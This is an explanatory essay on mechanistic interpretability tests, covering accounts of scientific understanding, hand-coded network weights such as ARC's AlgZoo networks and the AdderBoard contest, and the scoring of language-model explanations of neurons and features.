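# Tests of whether a trained neural network has been understood

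## What it means to understand a network whose weights are all known

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Programmers lay out the steps, but an automatic procedure called training sets most of the numbers in them, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. These learned numbers are the network's weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain how the internal workings of trained networks produce their behaviour.

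Anyone who holds a neural network's weights can print each one, rerun the network on any input and record every intermediate result. Yet researchers routinely say that nobody understands how these networks work. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say that nothing about the learning process is hidden but that understanding of it "remains primitive", which they attribute to complexity. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) raises much the same problem for neuroscientists. If we knew every connection in a network, the dynamics of every neuron and the whole history of its training, what would it mean to understand how the network computes?

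Knowing every weight is apparently not enough to understand a network. A researcher who says "we understand this part of the network" must mean something more, and several groups have proposed ways to check that claim. Their proposals are easiest to follow with a network small enough to read in full.

### Six weights

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, and two units in the middle. The first unit computes a − b and the second computes b − a. Each unit then replaces a negative result with zero, an operation that goes by the name ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". The output is the sum of the two:

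h₁ = ReLU(a − b),  h₂ = ReLU(b − a),  output = h₁ + h₂

The weights are the six multipliers: 1 and −1 into the first unit, −1 and 1 into the second, and 1 and 1 from the units to the output. They stay the same for every input. The activations, h₁ and h₂, depend on the input. For a = 5 and b = 3 they are 2 and 0, and the output is 2. The two units take the same inputs and together form a layer. A deep network stacks many layers, each taking the previous layer's activations as input.

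Loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. Suppose the network should output the distance between a and b, but the weight from the first unit to the output has reached only 0.9 so far in training. For the inputs 5 and 3, the network then outputs 1.8 instead of 2, an error of 0.2. A common loss squares the error, giving 0.04. The training procedure calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the average loss, makes those changes, and repeats.

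A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations. In this network, h₁ represents the amount by which a exceeds b. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) warns that researchers use "feature" both for the activation (h₁) and for the property it represents (the excess of a over b). Here "feature" means the property. A circuit is a part of the computation said to produce a particular behaviour. For inputs where a is larger, the first unit and its three connections are the whole circuit, since the second unit contributes nothing. One way to check this is ablation, which means replacing an activation with zero, an average or a value from another input to see what changes. Setting h₂ to zero leaves the answer correct when a is at least as large as b, and makes it zero otherwise.

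Language models do the same sort of thing on a much larger scale. Nearly all of them are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each token. In each layer, components called attention heads add information from earlier tokens to each list, and then a block of units much like the two above updates each list separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of 3 bits.

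At that scale, units tend not to match features one to one, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) therefore defines a feature as a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular weighted mixture of many units. It treats the network as a graph of units joined by weights, and a circuit as the smallest subgraph that performs a given task.

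### What philosophers have meant by understanding

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. They argue that scientists would use it constantly but would not be satisfied, because they would also want to understand how the predictions come about. A trained network is already such an oracle for its own behavior, since running it gives its output without error. Understanding the network must therefore be something that running it does not provide.

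The philosopher Henk de Regt locates understanding in the ability to see consequences without working them out. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) restates the criterion from his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*: a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences "without performing exact calculations". Someone who knows that the six-weight network measures the distance between a and b sees at once that swapping them, or adding 100 to both, leaves the output unchanged. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* presents this as an objective but limited test. Passing it is sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary, it suits mainly quantitative theories, and the result depends on the skills of the people involved. Understanding a phenomenon also requires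 an explanation that fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. A reviewer of the 2017 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubted that even this is enough, since a story made up to fit the facts might meet all the conditions. The same doubt applies to neural networks, because it is easy to produce a fluent story about what a unit does.

Wilkenfeld (2019) argues in *Understanding as Compression* that to understand something is to hold a small, accurate representation of it from which one can generate a lot of useful information. His example is a fellow student who memorised a long logic proof for an exam and would have been unable to continue if he had forgotten a step in the middle. A trained logician memorises far less and can rebuild the whole proof from a few facts and some general know-how. Wilkenfeld's measure, borrowed from statistics, adds the length of a general hypothesis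 to the length of the extra detail needed to recover the data from it. For the small network, "distance between a and b" replaces an endless table of inputs and outputs. A rule about recurring strings of symbols might shorten the proof for a computer without helping a person, and Wilkenfeld does not count that kind of saving, because his account depends on the person's ability to reconstruct the proof.

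The last of these ideas comes from work on causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a family of theories that treat causes as means of changing their effects. James Woodward gave an influential version in 2003, based on the notion of an intervention. Roughly, he holds that explaining an outcome requires being able to say how it would have differed had certain things been changed. Williams and colleagues connect this to neural networks, saying that an account of the parts responsible for a behaviour should make clear how one could alter or control that behaviour.

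*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats de Regt's and Wilkenfeld's accounts as complementary, and a description that satisfies one often satisfies the other, because a compact description is usually easier to reason with. But a description can satisfy both without providing Woodward's kind of knowledge. "It measures distance" is short and lets a person predict every output of the six-weight network, but not what happens when someone deletes the second unit. Predicting that requires knowing that the network splits the job between two units, which the outputs alone do not reveal. A network with a single ReLU unit and a direct connection from the inputs to the output can compute the same distance, as (a − b) + 2 × ReLU(b − a), and deleting its unit has a different effect.

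### The microprocessor experiment

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a near-identical version, the Atari video game system. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections accurately enough to simulate it running real games. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as the animal under study and three of these games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as its behaviours.

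They also said in advance that a successful method should lead towards the kind of layered description a student of computer architecture can give. The student can explain that the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers (small stores for a single number). The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

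None of the methods led to an understanding of the chip. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but it would be wrong to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and one game happens to depend on a function that another does not use while starting up. Next they measured how each transistor's activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel. A few showed strong, clean relationships, although the five they displayed have no direct role in setting that brightness. They also used a statistical method to infer how parts of the chip influence one another. It identified some connections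 correctly but missed others, including the obvious influence of the accumulator (the register that collects results) on the other registers.

The comparison with brains is open to dispute, as Jonas and Kording admit, and so is their choice of behaviours. They simulated only the start-up of each game, and they suggest that disabling transistors would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can isolate an operation more easily because they can feed a network any input they like. But ablation is the same procedure as disabling a transistor, so the main lesson largely applies to it too. A part can be necessary for a behaviour without that behaviour being its function.

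Jonas and Kording could tell that the methods had failed by comparing the results with textbook descriptions of the chip, which people had designed. Nobody designed the weights of a language model, so there is no textbook to check an explanation against.

Perhaps researchers should study how a network learns instead of its trained weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that code is far easier to understand than the millions of weights that hold what the network learned. Similarly, the rules by which brains develop and learn may be far simpler than the connections those rules produce, so neuroscientists might do well to study the rules. Simon and colleagues want a roughly similar theory of neural networks, which would start from the architecture, data, task and learning rule and mostly predict aggregate quantities such as performance.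 They compare this theory to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Such a theory could succeed completely without explaining how a particular network answers a particular kind of question, which is usually what people claim to know when they claim to understand part of a network.

### The common form of a test

The field has no agreed definition of a mechanistic description against which to check claims that a network has been understood. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little consensus on the main concepts. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that researchers apply the word "mechanistic" inconsistently even to established techniques. They define the field as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that humans can understand, but this leaves "understand"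 undefined. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. They would judge a proposed division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

Each test of understanding starts from an explanation, which may be a sentence, a diagram, a program, a formula or a set of weights. The researcher uses it to build something that can succeed or fail, such as a list of predictions or a working replacement for part of the network, and scores the result. (The idea of a replacement is old. Jonas and Kording mention the view that neuroscientists would understand a brain region once they could describe it well enough to swap in a synthetic part.) The score means little without a baseline, which is the score obtainable without the explanation.

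Suppose someone explains the six-weight network by saying that it subtracts b from a. We can score this explanation by counting how often it gives the right output across all 100 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9. It is right for the 55 pairs in which a is at least as large as b. The best constant guess, "1", is right for only 18, so the explanation is informative, but it is still wrong for almost half the pairs. A tester who happened to choose only pairs with the larger number first would have given it 100%.

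The published tests differ mainly in what the researcher has to produce: weights written by hand, predictions of behaviour, a readable substitute model, a circuit that still works when activations are shuffled, a deliberate change in behaviour, a short description counted in bits, a short proof, or an estimate of performance made without running the network. Each test can be judged by what it rewards, what can pass it without understanding, and what understanding it misses. The 100-pair test rewards only correct outputs. A table of all 100 answers passes it but has no answer for the pair 250 and 40. A person who has worked out that each unit handles one direction of the difference scores no higher than one who knows only that the network measures distance, although only the first could say what deleting a unit would do.

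## Writing the weights by hand

A person who knows that one unit handles each direction of the difference can write down all the weights of the six-weight network without training it. Several groups have turned this into a test for trained networks. The researcher uses an explanation of the trained network to set the weights of a new one, without training it, and checks whether the new network gives the same result.

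This test requires an explanation to give a number for every weight, or a recipe that computes one. A claim like "these units detect differences" can't be tested this way because it gives no numbers. But anyone can copy out the trained weights and get a perfect match without understanding anything, so each version of the test needs a rule about where the numbers may come from.

"The same result" can mean three things, each stronger than the last. The hand-written network may do the same task. It may match the trained network's performance at the same size, and so use its weights as efficiently. Or it may match the mechanism, with each unit in one network doing the job of a particular unit in the other. In the distance example, the version with a single ReLU unit meets the first two standards but not the third. It does the same task as the six-weight network, just as accurately and with only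 five weights, but it has no unit that responds when a is larger.

Some differences between two networks' weights do not matter. Swapping the two units of the six-weight network leaves every output the same. So does doubling the weights into one unit and halving the weight out of it, because ReLU(2z) equals 2 × ReLU(z). A fair comparison of mechanisms therefore has to reorder and rescale the units first.

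### The smaller of two numbers

The smallest complete case comes from *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of tiny trained networks for use as test cases in interpretability. The center (ARC) is a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. One family of these networks takes a list of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest, which in a list of two is the smaller number.

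The networks are recurrent, which means that they read the list one number at a time and carry their activations over from each step to the next. The two-number version has two units and ten weights, arranged in three matrices. After analysing the trained network, ARC wrote down these values by hand:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Input to units | 1 | −1 |
| Units to units | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
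| Units to outputs | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Both units start at zero. At each step the network multiplies the old activations by the units-to-units matrix, adds the new number times the input weights, and applies ReLU. After the last number it multiplies the activations by the output matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each position. The position with the higher logit is the network's answer.

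For the numbers 5 and 3, the first step gives ReLU(5) and ReLU(−5), so the activations are 5 and 0. In the second step, the units-to-units matrix turns these into −5 and 5, and the new number adds 3 and −3, for totals of −2 and 2. After ReLU, the activations are 0 and 2. The logits are then 0 − 2 = −2 for the first position and 2 − 0 = 2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the second number. The network also works when one of the numbers is negative. For −1 and 4, the activations are 0 and 1 after the first step and 5 and 0 after the second, and the logits are 5 and −5, so the network picks the first.

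The same steps work for any two numbers x0 and x1. After the first number the activations are ReLU(x0) and ReLU(−x0). One of these is always zero, and subtracting the second from the first always gives back x0. The units-to-units matrix performs exactly that subtraction, once in each direction, and produces −x0 and x0. Adding the second number and applying ReLU gives

h₁ = ReLU(x1 − x0),  h₂ = ReLU(x0 − x1)

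These are the two units of the six-weight network again, with the inputs in the other order. That network added them to get a distance. Here the output matrix subtracts them, and by the same rule as before the logits come to

logit for position 0 = x1 − x0,  logit for position 1 = x0 − x1

The first logit is higher exactly when x0 is the smaller number, so the network is right for every pair of unequal numbers.

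This hand-written network does the task perfectly at the same size as the trained one, which gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. Its mechanism is also close to the trained network's, since the trained weights have the same signs once ARC has rescaled the units. The perfect score is in one sense a mismatch, though, because an explanation that yields only these round numbers doesn't account for the trained network's mistakes. To explain those, ARC had to look at the exact sizes of the trained weights.

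The mismatch grows with the length of the list. For three numbers, the trained network has 32 weights and is right 98.5% of the time, while an improved version that ARC built by hand is right 99.99% of the time. For ten numbers, ARC's hand-built network is right 99% of the time and the trained network 95.3%. But the hand-built network uses 22 units instead of 16, and most of the trained network's units have no counterpart in it. ARC regards its explanation of the trained ten-number network as incomplete, even though the hand-built network would easily pass a test that measured only performance on the task.

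### Curve detectors in an image network

ARC's networks are tiny and do artificial tasks. The best-known attempt to rewrite part of a practical network used InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. One of its layers contains ten units that respond to curved edges, each to curves facing a different way. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out from the weights how the network builds these curve detectors, then used the main ideas to construct a set of artificial ones from scratch.

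The circuit runs through several layers and has about 50,000 weights. The first layer contains filters that respond to stripes and edges at particular angles. The next layers combine these into detectors for rough lines, then for clean lines and early versions of curves, and finally for curves. The weights at each stage follow roughly the same rule. A curve is made of short pieces tangent to it, so a curve detector has positive weights from line detectors wherever a line at that angle would lie on the curve.

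The ten curve detectors are nearly the same detector rotated to ten angles, and many of the units that feed them also come in rotated sets. Someone who understands one detector can therefore produce the rest by rotating it, without choosing 50,000 numbers one by one. This cuts the amount to explain by a factor of about 50. Chris Olah made the first artificial version of the detectors, and Nick Cammarata expanded it. They based its weights on the idea of the algorithm, not on the values in InceptionV1.

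Cammarata and colleagues compared the hand-written curve detectors with the originals by showing both sets synthetic curves of various radii and orientations and plotting the activations. The two sets responded in approximately the same way. This is stronger evidence than similar responses to a few photographs would be, because the test varied the two properties that define a curve detector, and a detector that responded to any edge would have produced a different plot.

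The comparison still uses clean drawings. The natural detectors can handle colours and textures, but the artificial ones are much worse at it. Some of the 50,000 trained weights presumably provide that robustness, and the simple account of lines and tangents does not explain how. A match on synthetic curves also cannot show whether the copies could replace the originals inside InceptionV1, because later layers depend on how the detectors respond to everything else in an image, including things that are not curves.

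The network also detects curves outside these ten units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and found further curve detectors that do not correspond to single units. A perfect copy of the ten known units would have missed them. The same paper shows that a copy may have to be very exact. A popular conversion of InceptionV1 to another software library had introduced small differences in one normalisation layer, which rescales activations, and these changed the network's behaviour significantly.

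### Memorising random facts

A person can use the geometry of curves to write weights by hand. Much of what a language model stores has no such pattern. For example, nothing about an athlete's name determines which sport they play. In July 2026, two researchers proposed a test for this kind of storage, which is whether anyone can hand-code a network that memorises random facts as efficiently as a trained one does.

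Each "fact" consists of two input tokens and a label, paired at random, so the network can only memorise them. The two researchers first trained many versions of a one-layer transformer on this task, with different parts switched off. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block of units that follows attention, mattered most. Adding it let a network learn between 60% and 373% more facts, depending on the other settings. They therefore removed nearly everything else. In the remaining network, each token has one weight into each unit when it comes first and another when it comes second. Each unit adds the two tokens' weights and applies ReLU, and a final set of weights turns the activations into a score for each label.

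Entrants may not find the weights by gradient descent, the usual training method, or by any other general-purpose optimiser. They may use formulas, greedy procedures and methods such as ridge regression, which solves a fitting problem in one calculation. The rule is meant to ensure that the procedure itself shows how the network stores facts. Entries are scored on the largest number of facts the network can hold, either with no errors or with at least 90% correct, and on how that number grows with the size of the network.

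In their own entry, the researchers assign each label a set of units, with overlaps between sets, and choose the token weights so that all of a label's units output zero whenever a fact has that label. Each of those units has a negative weight to the label's score, so the correct label scores exactly zero, and any other label scores below zero as long as at least one of its units is active. The researchers marked the correct label with inactive units because ReLU turns every negative total into the same zero, whereas active units vary in strength, and a wrong label with a few very active units could beat the right one.

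A small example shows why a label needs more than one unit. Let the first token be A or B and the second C or D. The pairs AC and BD have the label "yes", and AD and BC have the label "no". If "yes" had only one unit, that unit would have to be silent for AC and BD and active for AD and BC. To be silent for AC and BD, its totals for those pairs could not be above zero. These two totals add up to the same number as the totals for AD and BC, since both sums contain all four token weights. The totals for AD and BC therefore cannot both be above zero, so the unit cannot be active for both pairs.

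Two units per label solve the problem. For "yes", the first unit gets the weights A = 1, B = −1, C = −1, D = 1, and the second gets the same weights with the signs reversed. For "no", the first unit gets A = 1, B = −1, C = 1, D = −1, and the second again gets the reverse. With a weight of −1 from each unit to its label, the results are:

| Pair | "Yes" units | "No" units | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
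|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0 | −2 |
| BD | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0 | −2 |
| AD | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | −2 | 0 |
| BC | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | −2 | 0 |

This example has more units than the challenge allows. The challenge has fewer units than possible input tokens, so labels must share units. For each unit, a greedy procedure lists the facts that must leave it silent. It then assigns a weight of −1 to the tokens that occur most often in those facts, 0 to both tokens of any listed fact not yet covered, and 1 to every other token. Errors occur when all of a wrong label's units also happen to be silent.

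At 90% accuracy, the number of facts this construction can hold grows with the network's width d almost as fast as it does in trained networks, roughly as d^1.93 compared with d^1.97. But trained networks hold about 9.7 times as many facts as hand-coded ones of the same size. When the researchers required every fact to be correct, trained networks held about 27 times as many at one of the sizes they tested, and the gap widened as the networks grew.

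They also tested a hybrid with hand-coded token weights and trained output weights. It holds about 3.5 times fewer facts than a fully trained network at both levels of accuracy. To see how much of that success came from training alone, they compared it with a baseline that combines random token weights with trained output weights. The hybrid did much better, so the hand-coded token weights do contribute. The hybrid's results also suggest that a good part of the original shortfall came from the crude hand-coded output weights, which are all −1 or 0.

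The close match in exponents is weak evidence that the two schemes work alike. Each label takes a certain number of bits to specify and each weight can hold only a limited number, so the capacity of any reasonably efficient scheme grows about in proportion to the number of weights, which here is roughly d squared. The constant factor is more informative because it shows how much more efficiently trained networks store facts than anyone's explanation can account for.

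Theoretical work has found a similar gap between constructed and trained weights. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) calculates the weights of an MLP directly, in two parts, an encoder and a decoder. When the input vectors are spread evenly over a sphere, the number of weights needed to store facts grows at the same rate as in trained MLPs. Capacity rose about 3-fold with a trained encoder in place of the constructed one, about 4-fold with a trained decoder, and about 8-fold with both. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that a related construction can store F facts with a number of weights proportional to F log F, the best possible rate, when the vectors that represent the facts have no preferred direction. In experiments, the best version of this construction still needs about 6 to 10 times as many weights as an MLP trained by gradient descent.

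Even a construction that closed the gap might not explain the trained networks. The two researchers describe one that stores every possible fact without error using one more unit than there are input tokens. Each first token has its own unit and switches off those of the other first tokens. The second token then sets the remaining unit's activation to the number of the correct label. The extra unit is always on and helps the output weights turn that number into a choice. If the activation is v, each label k gets the score 2kv − k², which is highest when k = v. The network is therefore a lookup table with one row per first token. It obeys the rules about training, but the researchers doubt that a trained network would learn anything like it, since only two units are active for each fact. They had a similar reservation about the 2025 construction. In early trials, an adapted version of that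 construction beat both their hand-coded network and their hybrid but fell well short of the trained one.

Their own construction does not match the trained mechanism either. Its token weights take only three values, whereas those of a network trained on the same number of facts form three blurred clusters. In a network trained to its full capacity, the clusters are so spread out that they are hard to distinguish. More importantly, the trained networks seem to store facts as patterns of active units, while the hand-coded one uses patterns of silent units, and halving the constant factor would not change this difference.

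A trained network is also an odd standard for hand-written weights, because it shows how much the network learned in training, which can be less than the architecture can hold. One reader of the challenge studied a variant of the network that never learned more than 504 facts. Weights copied from a related variant that had learned 672 facts worked perfectly in it. The limit of 504 therefore came from training, and a hand-coder who only matched it would have fallen short of what the architecture can hold.

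One of the two researchers later commented that AI agents working on the challenge had found hand-coded solutions that performed about as well as the trained networks, and sometimes slightly better. He was writing from memory and wanted to check the solutions before sharing them. Meanwhile, he had given the agents the harder goal of finding constructions whose weights and activations also look like those of a trained network, and he thought they might be making progress.

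If the result holds up, a hand-written network can match a trained one at storing random facts, but it is less clear what anyone has understood. In this test, the ability to produce good weights counts as evidence of understanding. That is reasonable when a person has to think of the construction. But an agent that can try thousands of constructions and keep whichever scores best is itself doing a kind of optimisation, over programs instead of weights, and may end up with a program that nobody can explain. A person would then have to study that program, although a short one should be much easier to study than a trained network.

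### Ten-digit addition

Writing weights by hand works less well than training for random facts, but it can work much better for a task with a simple rule. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 test pairs. The contest began when he asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest such transformer they could. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 weights, and Codex produced one with 1,644.

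AdderBoard ranks trained and hand-coded networks separately. By April 2026 the smallest trained entry had 62 weights and the smallest hand-coded one had 10, and both got every test sum right. Smaller networks have appeared outside the ranking. Zarechnev and Anthropic's model Claude reported a trained adder with 57 weights in March, and *TinyAdder* claims a hand-coded one with 9, though it acknowledges that the design stretches the rules.

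The rules are meant to ensure that the network does the adding. It has to contain attention and write the answer one digit at a time, and the program that runs it may not pair up digits or keep track of carries. Papailiopoulos suggests checking this by changing the weights, after which the same program should work for a different task. The rules for counting weights are looser. A number that appears in twenty places counts once, and fixed codes for the position of each digit are not counted, so a count of 10 does not measure how much design went into a network. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, by the maker of a hand-coded entry with 36 weights, reports that the same network has 95 nonzero weights.

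Unlike people adding on paper, that 36-weight adder multiplies each digit by its place value and uses attention to combine the results, so that a single activation holds the whole sum. It subtracts the digits it has already written, leaving only the part of the sum still to write. To choose the next digit, the network compares what is left with each possible digit plus a half and takes the nearest. For 47 + 85, the total is 132, or 1.32 hundreds, which is nearest to 1.5, so the network writes 1. The remaining 32 is 3.2 tens, nearest to 3.5, so it writes 3. The final 2 is exactly halfway between 1.5 and 2.5, so it needs special treatment.

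The network never carries a 1 because it doesn't add digit by digit. The method requires one activation to hold eleven digits exactly. Ordinary 32-bit numbers hold only about seven, so the network runs in double precision. Its maker doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn this method, partly because the method's large scores would probably make training unstable and partly because hardly anyone trains in double precision.

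*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) describes the trained adder with 57 weights. The network places the ten digits along an arc of a circle, about 7.7 degrees apart, and uses attention to find the matching digits of the two numbers. It writes the answer starting from the ones place and uses two units to detect carries. A version with only one such unit got just 60% of the output tokens right. Zarechnev calls the write-up a weekend project and not a real scientific paper, so its account of the mechanism deserves some caution. But the design alone shows that the network differs from the 36-weight adder, which starts from the highest place and keeps the whole sum in one number instead of handling carries.

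Both networks do the task, and the hand-coded one uses fewer weights. But someone who used it to explain the trained network would get nearly every step wrong. Papailiopoulos claims only that each hand-coded entry is a "constructive proof" that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find that solution.

Trained adders also differ from one another, so a hand-coded adder could at best match one of them. According to Zarechnev and Claude, an earlier version with 67 weights amplifies a different part of its activations, and making the network reuse more of its weights led it to handle carries differently. The result of training also depends on the examples. Long chains of carries, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, almost never occur in random sums. When 80% of the early training examples involved many carries, all three training runs of a 74-weight version succeeded, compared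 with about one in ten earlier runs of a similar network.

Zarechnev and Claude still learned something about training from hand-coding. They took one of their tricks from a hand-coded adder with 40 weights. They used the same matrix for two parts of attention and rotated one of the results by a learned angle, which saved 11 weights. When researchers know that a small solution exists, they know where to look and how much of a trained network's size the task doesn't require.

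### Compiling programs into weights

Writing weights by hand is slow, and researchers have automated part of the work. RASP, which Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in 2021, is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Two operations together describe an attention head. One selects which positions in the text each position looks at, and the other averages values over those positions. Other operations transform the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. For example, to find what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x, a program marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, selects all positions up to the current one, and averages the marks.

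Tracr, a compiler that researchers at DeepMind released in 2023, translates RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. Anyone who can write a suitable program for a task can use such a compiler to produce a network that does it. This makes the weakest version of the test very easy to pass, since the programmer needs to understand only the task and not any trained network.

Compilers are more useful for checking other methods. As with Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, researchers know what each part of a compiled transformer is for, in this case from its program, so they can check whether an interpretability method recovers it. A method that succeeds on compiled transformers may still fail on trained networks, because Tracr normally gives each variable in the program its own separate place in the activations, and trained networks often do not separate their features this way.

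## Predicting what the network does from an explanation

Most explanations of parts of networks are sentences, such as "this unit responds to days of the week". A sentence like this doesn't give any weights, but people can use it to make predictions. A tester can give it to someone who has never seen the unit, show them new text, ask where the unit will be active, and compare their answers with the real activations. The same test works for outputs. Someone who knows only that the six-weight network measures distance can predict its answer for 250 and 40.

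Large networks have far too many units for people to test this way, so the predictor is usually another language model.

### Simulating a neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied this test to GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights and 307,200 of the units often called neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and picked the 20 on which a given neuron was most active. They gave these 20 texts, with the neuron's activation on each token, to GPT-4, a much larger model, which wrote a short description of the neuron. They then gave only this description and some text to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, which predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the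 predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, uses the example of a neuron that responds to "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the text is "Please stop. Don't stop", with each word as one token, and the real activations are 0, 0, 0 and 8. A simulator given the description "the word 'stop'" might predict 0, 10, 0 and 10, which has a correlation of 0.58 with the real activations. A better description would lead it to predict 0, 0, 0 and 10, for a correlation of 1. (Correlation ignores overall scale, so predicting 10 instead of 8 does not lower it.) But if the text were just "Don't stop", both descriptions would score 1, so the score depends on the choice of text as well as the description.

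OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had a description scoring at least 0.8, but OpenAI called most of these neurons "not very interesting". Scores were lower in later layers and dropped sharply when the researchers tried to explain larger models. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147.

The researchers got much higher scores by explaining directions in the space of activations instead of single neurons. They started from random directions and repeatedly adjusted each one to raise its score. In layer 10 these directions averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. Directions may be a better unit of explanation than neurons, or the search may only have found directions that are easy to describe, whether or not the network uses them.

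Bills and colleagues had a stricter score too. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's predictions for the next token moved:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

A description that does no better than the average scores 0. This score takes a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

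### High scores and wrong descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They read each one literally, as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. To test whether the neuron is active on everything that fits, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each into a sentence. To test whether it is active on anything else, they searched a large body of text for whatever made the neuron active.

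On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the phrases they responded to did fit. The "days of the week" neuron was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The descriptions were far from worthless, since descriptions paired with random neurons got almost nothing right. But among these 300, a higher score from GPT-4 did not go with a more accurate description. (All 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation to appear.)

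Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can get a perfect score. For example, a neuron might respond only to "2000" but be described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues scored each description on ten pieces of text, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. This test would reveal the mistake only if one of the five random texts contained "2001". If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%, so the description would almost certainly get a perfect score.

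Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour as their descriptions suggest. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation from "The year after 2000 is" while the model reads "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. They ran such tests on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places, changing larger and larger groups of neurons. On most tasks, picking neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as picking them at random. Picking neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked much better, so suitable neurons existed but the descriptions did not identify them. Even then, changing the answer took hundreds of neurons, which suggests that single neurons were the wrong thing to describe.

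### Cheaper tests

Later work has mostly described features, the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. There can be millions of them, so predicting each one's activation on every token takes too much compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced this task with simpler tests. In detection, the predictor reads a description and several short passages and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the right tokens are marked. Embedding scoring instead uses a small model to measure how similar each passage is to the description.

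| Method | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

The human ratings cover only 81 descriptions, but they give little reason to spend more compute on simulation. Paulo and colleagues found that features scored well above neurons, and that descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B were about as good as those written by people. GPT-4's descriptions had been worse than people's in 2023. Guessing would score 0.5 on both detection and fuzzing. One feature, described as feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence, scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another, described as nouns that refer to "people, places, ideas, or concepts", scored 0.68 and 0.56.

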